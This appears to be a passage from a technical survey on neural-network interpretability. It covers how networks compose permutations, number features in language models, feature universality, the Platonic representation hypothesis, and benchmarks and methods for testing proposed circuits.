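Researchers have debated universality in the most detail for networks that combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons receives two of these permutations, a and b, and has to identify ab, the result of applying b and then a.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm based on representations in the mathematical sense, which assign a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The simplest useful one is the sign, which is +1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, obtained from the 5 × 5 matrices that rearrange five coordinates by removing the one direction that no rearrangement changes.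 Both are irreducible, which means they don't split into smaller representations.

With ρ(a) for the matrix of a, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings supply ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. The output layer scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the matrix is then the identity.

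For modular addition the matrices are rotations, with one representation per frequency, so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

For five objects, the standard score is the number of objects that c puts in the same place as ab, minus 1. The "signed standard" representation multiplies each standard matrix by the sign of its permutation.

| How c differs from ab | Standard | Sign | Signed standard | Standard + ½ sign |
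|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| One swap | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Three objects rotated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two separate swaps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Four objects rotated | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Five objects rotated | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Three rotated, two swapped | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Margin | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the sign and standard scores together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with an approximation built from only these scores lowered the test loss by 70%. The embeddings used only 17 independent directions out of a possible 120, 16 for the entries of the standard matrices and one for the sign. Removing the standard version of ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

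Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. Most learned two representations, typically the sign and standard representations, but some learned others or more than two. Across seven groups, transformers consistently learned fewer representations than simpler networks, despite having more parameters. They concluded that weak but not strong universality holds here.

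Networks learned the standard representation more often than the signed one, although the signed one performs better at a fixed weight norm. This is hard to explain with any account based on small weights. Adding half the sign score raises the standard representation's margin from 2 to 3 (see table), which may partly explain the result. The correlations reported for the main network imply that it added about two-thirds of the sign score, enough for this increase.

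### Matrices or cosets

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. According to the paper, the network multiplies no matrices except the 1×1 matrices of the sign representation, and it computes properties of the product ab, such as whether ab moves object 1 to position 5.

Permutation *b* moves object 1 to a middle position, and *a* then moves it on. The answer is yes only if *a* sends that middle position to position 5. A neuron can test this by giving the five middle positions the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the number for the position where *b* puts object 1 and subtracts the number for the position that *a* sends to 5. The total is 0 if the two positions match. Otherwise it is positive or negative, and a second neuron with opposite signs covers the negative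 case. The networks that matched athletes' names used cancelling scores in the same way.

The permutations of five objects that put a given object in a given position form a coset. There are 25 of these cosets, one for each object and position, and knowing which ones a permutation belongs to is enough to identify it.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. More than 99.2% of the neurons showed some concentration on the cosets of a subgroup, and most of these were almost constant within each coset. Removing the remaining neurons changed the accuracy of only two of the 128 networks, to 99% and 98%. When they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account explains this, because the absolute value lets a neuron detect a mismatch in either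 direction.

The logits can't show which algorithm a network uses, because both algorithms can produce the same ones. Suppose a network gives candidate c one point for each object that c and ab put in the same place. The total equals the standard score plus 1, whether the network computes it by testing membership in 25 cosets or by multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues argue along these lines that most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm is equally consistent with the coset algorithm.

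### An explanation checked by proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a relationship between neurons that both earlier accounts had missed. Each neuron uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had reported. A complete standard circuit also has at least one neuron for each of the 25 questions, and all of these neurons use the same five numbers for the middle positions. The output weights then lower the score of any candidate for which the answer to a question would be yes when the correct answer is no.

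Because the numbers are shared, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from ab. This symmetry makes it possible to test the explanation by proof. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds an idealised network following the explanation exactly and calculates its margin. One run is enough because the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs. The program then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the ideal ones. The real network must be right on every pair where this bound is smaller than the margin.

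Wu and colleagues applied the program to 100 networks trained to compose permutations of five objects. For 45 of them, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time needed to check every pair of permutations. A similar program based on cosets alone gave no accuracy guarantee for any network, because cosets leave too many of the weights unspecified. This doesn't refute the coset account, since a better proof based on cosets might still give a guarantee. But Stander and colleagues' interventions are weak evidence for that account, because the results pointed in the same direction when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm.

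For about half the networks, the new explanation also failed to give a useful guarantee. Many of these networks either lacked neurons for some of the questions or used different numbers in different neurons. The latter had a higher loss and larger weights than the tidy networks, which suggests that their training had stopped at a poor local minimum. Networks with the same architecture, task and training method thus differed in how close they came to an optimum, as well as in which representations they learned.

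Wu and colleagues also explain why the standard representation is more common than the signed one. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the signed one. More generally, the fewer neurons a representation needs, the more often it appears. Chughtai and colleagues' main network had 128 hidden neurons, so a signed circuit would have filled most of the layer. This is one of the few cases in which neuron count is a better predictor than weight norm, although Wu and colleagues noticed the pattern after the experiments and did not test it by varying the network's width.

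The coset picture may extend to other groups. McCracken and colleagues regard it as consistent with their approximate cosets in modular addition. *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, by McCracken, Wei and colleagues, reports exact and approximate coset circuits for the rotations and reflections of a polygon. But researchers still learn which representations a particular network uses only by examining it after training, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out.

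### Numbers in language models

Language models show much wider agreement in how they represent whole numbers. Many models have a separate token, with its own embedding vector, for each number from 0 to 999. Any part of the vector that repeats every ten numbers carries information about the last digit. A Fourier transform over the 1,000 embeddings shows repeating patterns like this as spikes, and the most prominent have periods of 2, 5 and 10.

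*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies in the models' number embeddings were the same in all eight. Two random sets of 63 from about 500 frequencies would share only about eight. The embeddings of randomly chosen word fragments showed no such agreement. However, the pattern of similarities between numbers matched less closely in some of the Phi models.

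*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives one of several proposed accounts of how language models add with these features. It describes each number as a point on a helix, which combines circles of several periods with a straight line that represents the number's size. In this account, the model rotates the helices for a and b to obtain the one for a + b, much as the clock algorithm does.

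In other studies, models seem to do arithmetic by combining several methods rather than using one formula. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and concluded that the model combines many such heuristics. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate size of the answer, while another used what amounts to a lookup table, in which final digits of 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together, a range of 90 to 99 and a last digit of 5 determine the answer, 95.

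These accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 5 is both a heuristic and a feature with period 10. Still, a helix in the embeddings doesn't by itself show that later layers rotate it.

### Agreement that comes from the data

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined, including several that are not transformers, and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. The same spikes appear without a model when each number's embedding is replaced by a count of how often the number occurs in the training text, because people write some kinds of number, such as round ones, more often than others.

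A Fourier spike also doesn't guarantee that a model can use the feature. For example, a model could represent each number from 0 to 99 by a single value, A times its last digit plus B times its tens digit. With A = 1 and B = 0.01, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.09, so the last digit is easy to read. With A = B = 1, 37 and 46 both get the value 10, so the value doesn't determine the last digit. The Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the average value for each last digit.

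To test whether real features are usable, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They then trained linear probes to read each number's remainder after division by 2 or 10. The table gives the probes' scores on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Source of the embeddings | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | Remainder mod 2 | Remainder mod 10 |
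|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Raw frequency of each number | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but variation among numbers with the same last digit obscured that signal. Adding residual connections to the LSTM made the remainders readable.

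Changes to the training text also affected the two kinds of agreement differently. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the spikes remained but the probes fell to chance. The transformer's mod-10 score fell from 85 to 29 when they exchanged the numbers in one passage for those in another, and to 45 when they limited each training sequence to one number. This suggests that number frequencies are enough to produce the spikes, but usable features come from the words and other numbers that appear nearby.

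Whether models trained only on addition learned the same features depended on how the numbers were split into tokens. In sums of numbers with up to nine digits, each token held three digits, so every output token was a sum modulo 1,000. Networks trained with AdamW and with Muon both learned clear features with periods 2, 5 and 10. When every number and answer fitted into one token, the task involved no remainders, and the features varied with the optimiser and the seed. One AdamW network generalised, but another with a different seed never did.

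The periods also changed with the base. Networks trained on base-15 addition learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, which has no pair of coprime factors greater than 1, the peaks appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 thus suit decimal notation rather than addition in general. In the models trained on text, probes for remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 were also near chance.

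This doesn't make the features in large models superficial. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 in models of up to 671 billion parameters, and Štefánik and colleagues recovered the values of numbers in ordinary sentences from most layers of the models they tested, usually with over 90% accuracy. But agreement on frequencies alone is weak evidence that two models compute the same way.

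### Neurons and dictionary features

Most of what a language model represents has no mathematical description to compare it with, so researchers look for matches between models directly. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed. Across 100 million tokens, only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model.

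A low figure for neurons is not surprising if networks use superposition, because two networks could represent the same features but spread them over their neurons differently. Researchers often get around this with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare a transformer with Mamba, a language model with a recurrent design, and found that most features in one had a similar counterpart in the other.

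However, the features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The share varied with the type of autoencoder, but seeds led to different features in three language models.

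If two dictionaries for one network share only 30% of their features, a 30% match between two different networks is weak evidence of how much the networks differ. Comparisons between networks need the overlap between dictionaries for the same network as a baseline. The low overlap also makes it hard to test whether a network has learned an optimal set of features, because dictionary learning doesn't identify a unique set.

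### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can also compare whole representations without identifying features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text.

The main test used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, it found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. For that image's caption, it found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. It then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten selected images. More capable language models had a larger overlap with vision models.

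Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this test with far more images. For one pair of models, the overlap was 13.5% with 1,024 examples, against about 1% by chance. With 15 million examples, it was 0.8%, which is still far above chance for a collection that size. In the larger collection, each example has much closer neighbours, and the two models differ on which are closest. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models continued to agree as the collection grew.

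The overlap between images and text remained stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. The link between language models' ability and their overlap with vision models also levelled off for recent models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways that model size alone can raise similarity scores. With a fixed number of examples, many measures give wider representations a higher score even when the representations are unrelated. If researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, deeper models also have more chances of a high score.

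To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the images and captions 200 times, repeated the whole analysis each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the models still matched in which examples were neighbours, but not in how far apart the examples were. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. For linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the similarities among all examples at once, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45.

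Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge on local relationships rather than on a common global structure. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the remaining agreement may be coarse rather than local, because the ten nearest neighbours among only 1,024 examples may have little in common beyond a broad category. The test with millions of examples supports their reading, at least for images and captions.

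Some of the disagreement may come from the data rather than the models. A caption leaves out much of what is in an image, and this loss lowers any measured similarity. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) expresses linear CKA as the underlying alignment multiplied by a reliability factor for each kind of data. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, perfectly aligned models would score 0.4. This correction applies to CKA, so it doesn't directly explain why the nearest neighbours diverge in larger collections.

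Even perfect alignment would not establish the second half of the hypothesis, that representations converge on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but sees no reason to say this, because the probability distribution of events in the world is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that measures based on correlation cannot distinguish a representation of something in the world from a spurious pattern that accompanies it. The number spikes are a small example, because models can agree on them closely while reflecting only how often people write each number.

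### When agreement is evidence of an optimum

Agreement between networks is better evidence that a solution suits the task if it persists when everything else the networks share is changed. The periodic features in multi-digit addition partly meet this standard. They appeared with two optimisers and without any ordinary text, but they changed with the number base. Even a feature that persisted through every such change might only be easy for gradient descent to find. To show that it is optimal, someone would have to define a measure and independently calculate its best value, as in the margin theorem for modular addition. Nobody has done this for how networks represent images or text.

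When a symmetry of the task makes several solutions equally good, as with the frequencies for a prime n, variation between seeds is not evidence against an optimum. But no relabelling of five objects turns the standard representation into the signed one, so a full theory of the learned circuit has to explain why one is more common. Representation theory predicts the family of circuits, and the number of neurons each circuit needs matches how often it appears, but neither predicts which circuits a given seed will produce.

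## What constructions offer to interpretability

A construction can help researchers study a trained network even if the two don't match. It can suggest what to look for, put a limit on how many features a layer could compute, or supply test networks whose circuits are already known.

### A candidate algorithm to test

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies for explaining a network. One is to find a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for its variables, but Méloux and colleagues know of no systematic method for choosing candidates. Constructions are one source of them, and each specifies intermediate values to look for.

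The usual test of a candidate is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the candidate predicts. For example, there are two natural ways to compute the XOR of two bits:

- **Formula A** computes (x OR y) and NOT (x AND y), then takes the AND of the results.
- **Formula B** computes (x AND NOT y) and (y AND NOT x), then takes the OR of the results.

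The formulas agree on every input, but an intervention can distinguish them. Suppose a neuron holds the first intermediate value of one of the formulas. On the input (1, 0), the network outputs 1. We then replace the neuron's activation with its activation on (1, 1). If the network uses formula A, the neuron holds (x OR y), which is 1 for both inputs, so the output stays at 1. If it uses formula B, the neuron holds (x AND NOT y), which drops to 0, so the output becomes 0.

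Researchers can also use a construction to replace part of a network. In a 2020 study described by Sharkey and colleagues, Cammarata and colleagues tested their account of the curve detectors in an image-recognition network by substituting simple handmade parts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did the same kind of test when they rebuilt a network from three numbers.

Several constructions in earlier sections were useful as candidates for the circuits that networks learn. Researchers knew from the doubling construction which positions to check in multi-hop lookup, and the search for Adler and Shavit's codes led to a way of reading Boolean formulas from a network's weights.

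### Limits on the number of features

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose the size of its dictionary. Adler and Shavit's bound, by which n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, might seem to give a maximum. For 4,096 neurons, n²/log₂ n is about 1.4 million. But this figure would limit a real layer only under several assumptions:

- The features are about as hard to specify as a random list of ANDs.
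- The network has a fixed number of layers, with square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight.
- The omitted constant factor is close to 1.
- The dictionary contains only features that these layers compute. In a transformer, residual connections also carry features from earlier layers.

The last assumption fails for most dictionaries, because researchers usually train them on everything a layer's activations contain. The bound is therefore better suited to counting the features that a block of layers adds.

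Limits on reading features are no more help in choosing a dictionary size. Shi and colleagues review a result by Garg and colleagues (2026) on the width needed for a fixed linear map to read d features accurately whenever at most k are active. A width on the order of k² log d is enough, and for small k the minimum is not much lower. If a decoder instead works out which features are active on each input, a width on the order of k log(d/k) is enough. With a million features and 10 active at a time, these widths are about 1,400 and 120, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the number of features raises the first by only 5%, so such results limit how many features can be active at once much more than how many a dictionary should contain.

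The limit also depends on how many layers the network can use. Li and colleagues compared two ways of computing pairwise ANDs from their random code. With k⁴ features, gates that read each AND directly from the stored vector need a width of about 50k log k. If the network first recovers the individual features and then combines them, about 18k log k is enough. A limit derived for one layer can therefore be almost three times too high for a network that uses two.

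### Test networks with known circuits

Researchers can't easily test a circuit-finding tool on an ordinary network, because they don't know which circuits the network actually uses. Transformers compiled by Tracr have known circuits, but in *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) decided against using the compiled weights directly, because they are mostly zeros and the networks have no features in superposition. A tool tuned on such networks might do badly on trained ones.

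InterpBench instead contains 86 transformers, each trained to follow a specified circuit. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 for choosing which of two names completes a sentence.

Gupta and colleagues assigned each attention head and feed-forward layer in the compiled model to a counterpart in a new, slightly larger transformer. During training, they applied the same interchange interventions to both models and penalised any difference in output. Parts outside the assigned circuit could still contribute to the output, so they added a second penalty for any change in output when they swapped activations outside the circuit. They trained the 16 main models until both kinds of intervention gave the right result on every validation example.

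The resulting weights were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained transformer than Tracr's weights were. Deleting the parts that a circuit-finding tool had rejected also changed the new models' accuracy in a way closer to what happens in ordinary models.

On the benchmark, ACDC, which intervenes on connections to find the ones that matter, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons on a few circuits had found little difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which also uses gradients, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

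This ranking may not hold for ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues found that the models had unusually small gradients, possibly because training had continued until the interventions worked perfectly. Small gradients could put gradient-based tools at a disadvantage. The known circuits may also be incomplete. Replacing activations outside a circuit with their average had no effect, but setting them to zero sometimes did. Those parts may contribute something, or zeroing may just be an unreliable test, as many researchers believe.

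The models are also very small, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a tool that can't find these circuits is unlikely to find the right ones in a large language model.

### Eighty-five circuits for XOR

Each InterpBench network has one designated circuit, but an ordinary network may have many circuits that pass the usual tests. To count them, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every subnetwork.

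They ran each subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these subnetworks as a logic gate whose values matched its activations. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per subnetwork.

They also tried the other strategy, starting from formulas A and B above and searching for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. Both formulas passed every interchange intervention, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. An intervention on one neuron can distinguish the formulas if we fix the meaning of its activations in advance. But a search can use different neurons, or different cut-offs between 0 and 1, for each formula.

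The problem grew with the size of the network. The table gives the median number of explanations for networks trained on one logic gate:

| Strategy | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find a subnetwork, then interpret it | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose a formula, then locate it | 8 | 3,700 |

The counts in the first row are too low, because for these networks the researchers examined only subnetworks that left out more than 30% of the components. No network had exactly one interpreted subnetwork, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of a formula. Choosing the sparsest explanation didn't identify a unique one either.

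Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Spare neurons may therefore be part of the problem, and a network that has to use its neurons fully may be easier to explain. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals overstate the disagreement about algorithms, because they count the same formula in different neurons as separate explanations. Which neurons compute the formula matters to someone who wants to edit the network, but less to someone who only wants to know how it computes XOR. The subnetwork test is also lenient, because a part of the network passes if it can do the task alone, regardless of what the rest contributes when the whole network runs. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason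 for everything an explanation leaves out, and InterpBench's second penalty enforces something close to this. They also mention the more practical option of accepting several explanations, as long as each one helps people predict or control the network.

For constructions, the result means that finding one in a trained network isn't enough. Formula A passed every test, but so did formula B.

### Brackets without the textbook method

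Larger networks can also solve a task in ways that the expected construction doesn't suggest. The textbook way to check nested brackets of several types is to keep a stack (a list of the brackets still open) and match each closing bracket with the latest entry. Someone looking for this method in a transformer might expect a head that attends from each closing bracket to its partner.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied such languages with a limit on how deeply the brackets can nest, using theory and controlled experiments to criticise methods that examine parts of a network separately. A workshop version, *(Un)interpretability of Transformers* (2023), reports that ordinary training reached "vastly different solutions" even when the architecture was severely constrained. Wen and colleagues conclude that a claim based on a single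 head or weight matrix can be misleading. Whether a network has a head with the expected attention pattern is therefore weak evidence about whether it uses a stack.

### The cost of searching

Checking every circuit, as Méloux and colleagues did for XOR, is impossible in a large model. A model with 144 attention heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of heads, before counting neurons or connections. Practical tools therefore score components individually and can miss components that matter only in combination.

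A better algorithm may not remove this obstacle. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines the problem using complexity theory. Méloux and colleagues cite it as showing that such questions are intrinsically hard to compute, and suggest that interpretability may therefore have fundamental limits.

One argument for using constructions is that checking a specific proposal can take far less computation than searching for one. If a construction specifies the layer and the intermediate values, researchers can go straight to interventions. The saving is smaller if they still have to search for the neurons that hold each value, and it disappears if the construction is wrong.

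### How to avoid finding only what one expects

Starting from a construction makes it easier to find that construction in a network but harder to notice other algorithms. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a search that starts from specified algorithms can't discover any others. For example, a search for only the standard doubling construction would have missed the parity-associative method that Li, Guo and Andreas found for tracking shuffles.

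Expectations can also influence how people interpret individual features. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which people interpreted a direction in the activations of the language model BERT by looking at the texts that activated it most. People gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts they saw. Sharkey and colleagues add that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

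Good scores don't rule out this mistake. Shi and colleagues report that, on several evaluations, sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Interventions can also mislead, because changing an activation may switch on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

A fairer test would settle the predictions before anyone trains the network:

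1. Write down the construction, its intermediate values and the layers where they should appear. Do the same for at least one rival that gives the same answers.
2. Choose interventions for which the candidates predict different outputs, and decide what result would count against each candidate.
3. Train networks from many random starts, and keep some untrained networks as a control.
4. Use one set of inputs to locate each candidate's variables, with the same freedom to search for every candidate.
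5. Compare the candidates on interventions with new inputs, including unusual ones. Also change activations outside each proposed circuit, which should leave the output alone.

The test must allow for the results "none of these" and "the test can't tell". Including a rival explanation matters because an intervention can seem to support one explanation without ruling out another, as happened in the dispute over networks that combine permutations. A comparison planned in advance could have revealed that problem.

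Such a test would also meet the highest of six standards that Shi and colleagues set for claims about features, which is that an explanation should predict the effects of changes it wasn't fitted to. The test takes more work than confirming one candidate, and it works only if someone can think of a good rival.

### Should a theory of learning guide interpretability?

A construction describes what a network could compute, but researchers still need a reason to expect training to find it. Simon and colleagues argue that a mathematical theory of training could help provide one. They compare such a theory to the theory of evolution, which makes an organism's parts easier to understand by explaining how they arose.

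They also want theorists to examine assumptions that interpretability researchers usually take for granted. These include the ideas that features are directions in activation space, that a circuit occupies a limited part of the network, that only a few features matter on any one input, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory could show when each assumption holds.

Sharkey and colleagues also think theories of why networks generalise are worth exploring, but they were less impressed with the results by early 2025. The theories they list, including work on simplicity bias and on very wide networks, either had not produced mathematical objects that interpretability could easily use or had not been connected to interpretability. They think researchers can make progress without firm foundations, since even confused concepts can be useful. They also warn that concentrating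 on toy models may encourage methods that fail on real ones, and they want researchers to judge explanations partly by whether they help with practical tasks better than other methods do.

Simon and colleagues accept that theorists currently understand only objects far simpler than large language models. But they argue that partial theories are already useful, for example in choosing the learning rate of a large model from experiments on small ones. Choosing a learning rate helps with training, but it doesn't identify any circuit. They also concede that a theory of training would be too low-level to explain on its own what features mean, and they expect it to work alongside interpretability rather than replace it.

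The graph experiments of Ye and colleagues are a small example of this kind of help. The researchers analyzed training only in a simplified network, much simpler than a language model, but they could use the analysis to predict which of two circuits the network would learn and how to change the outcome.
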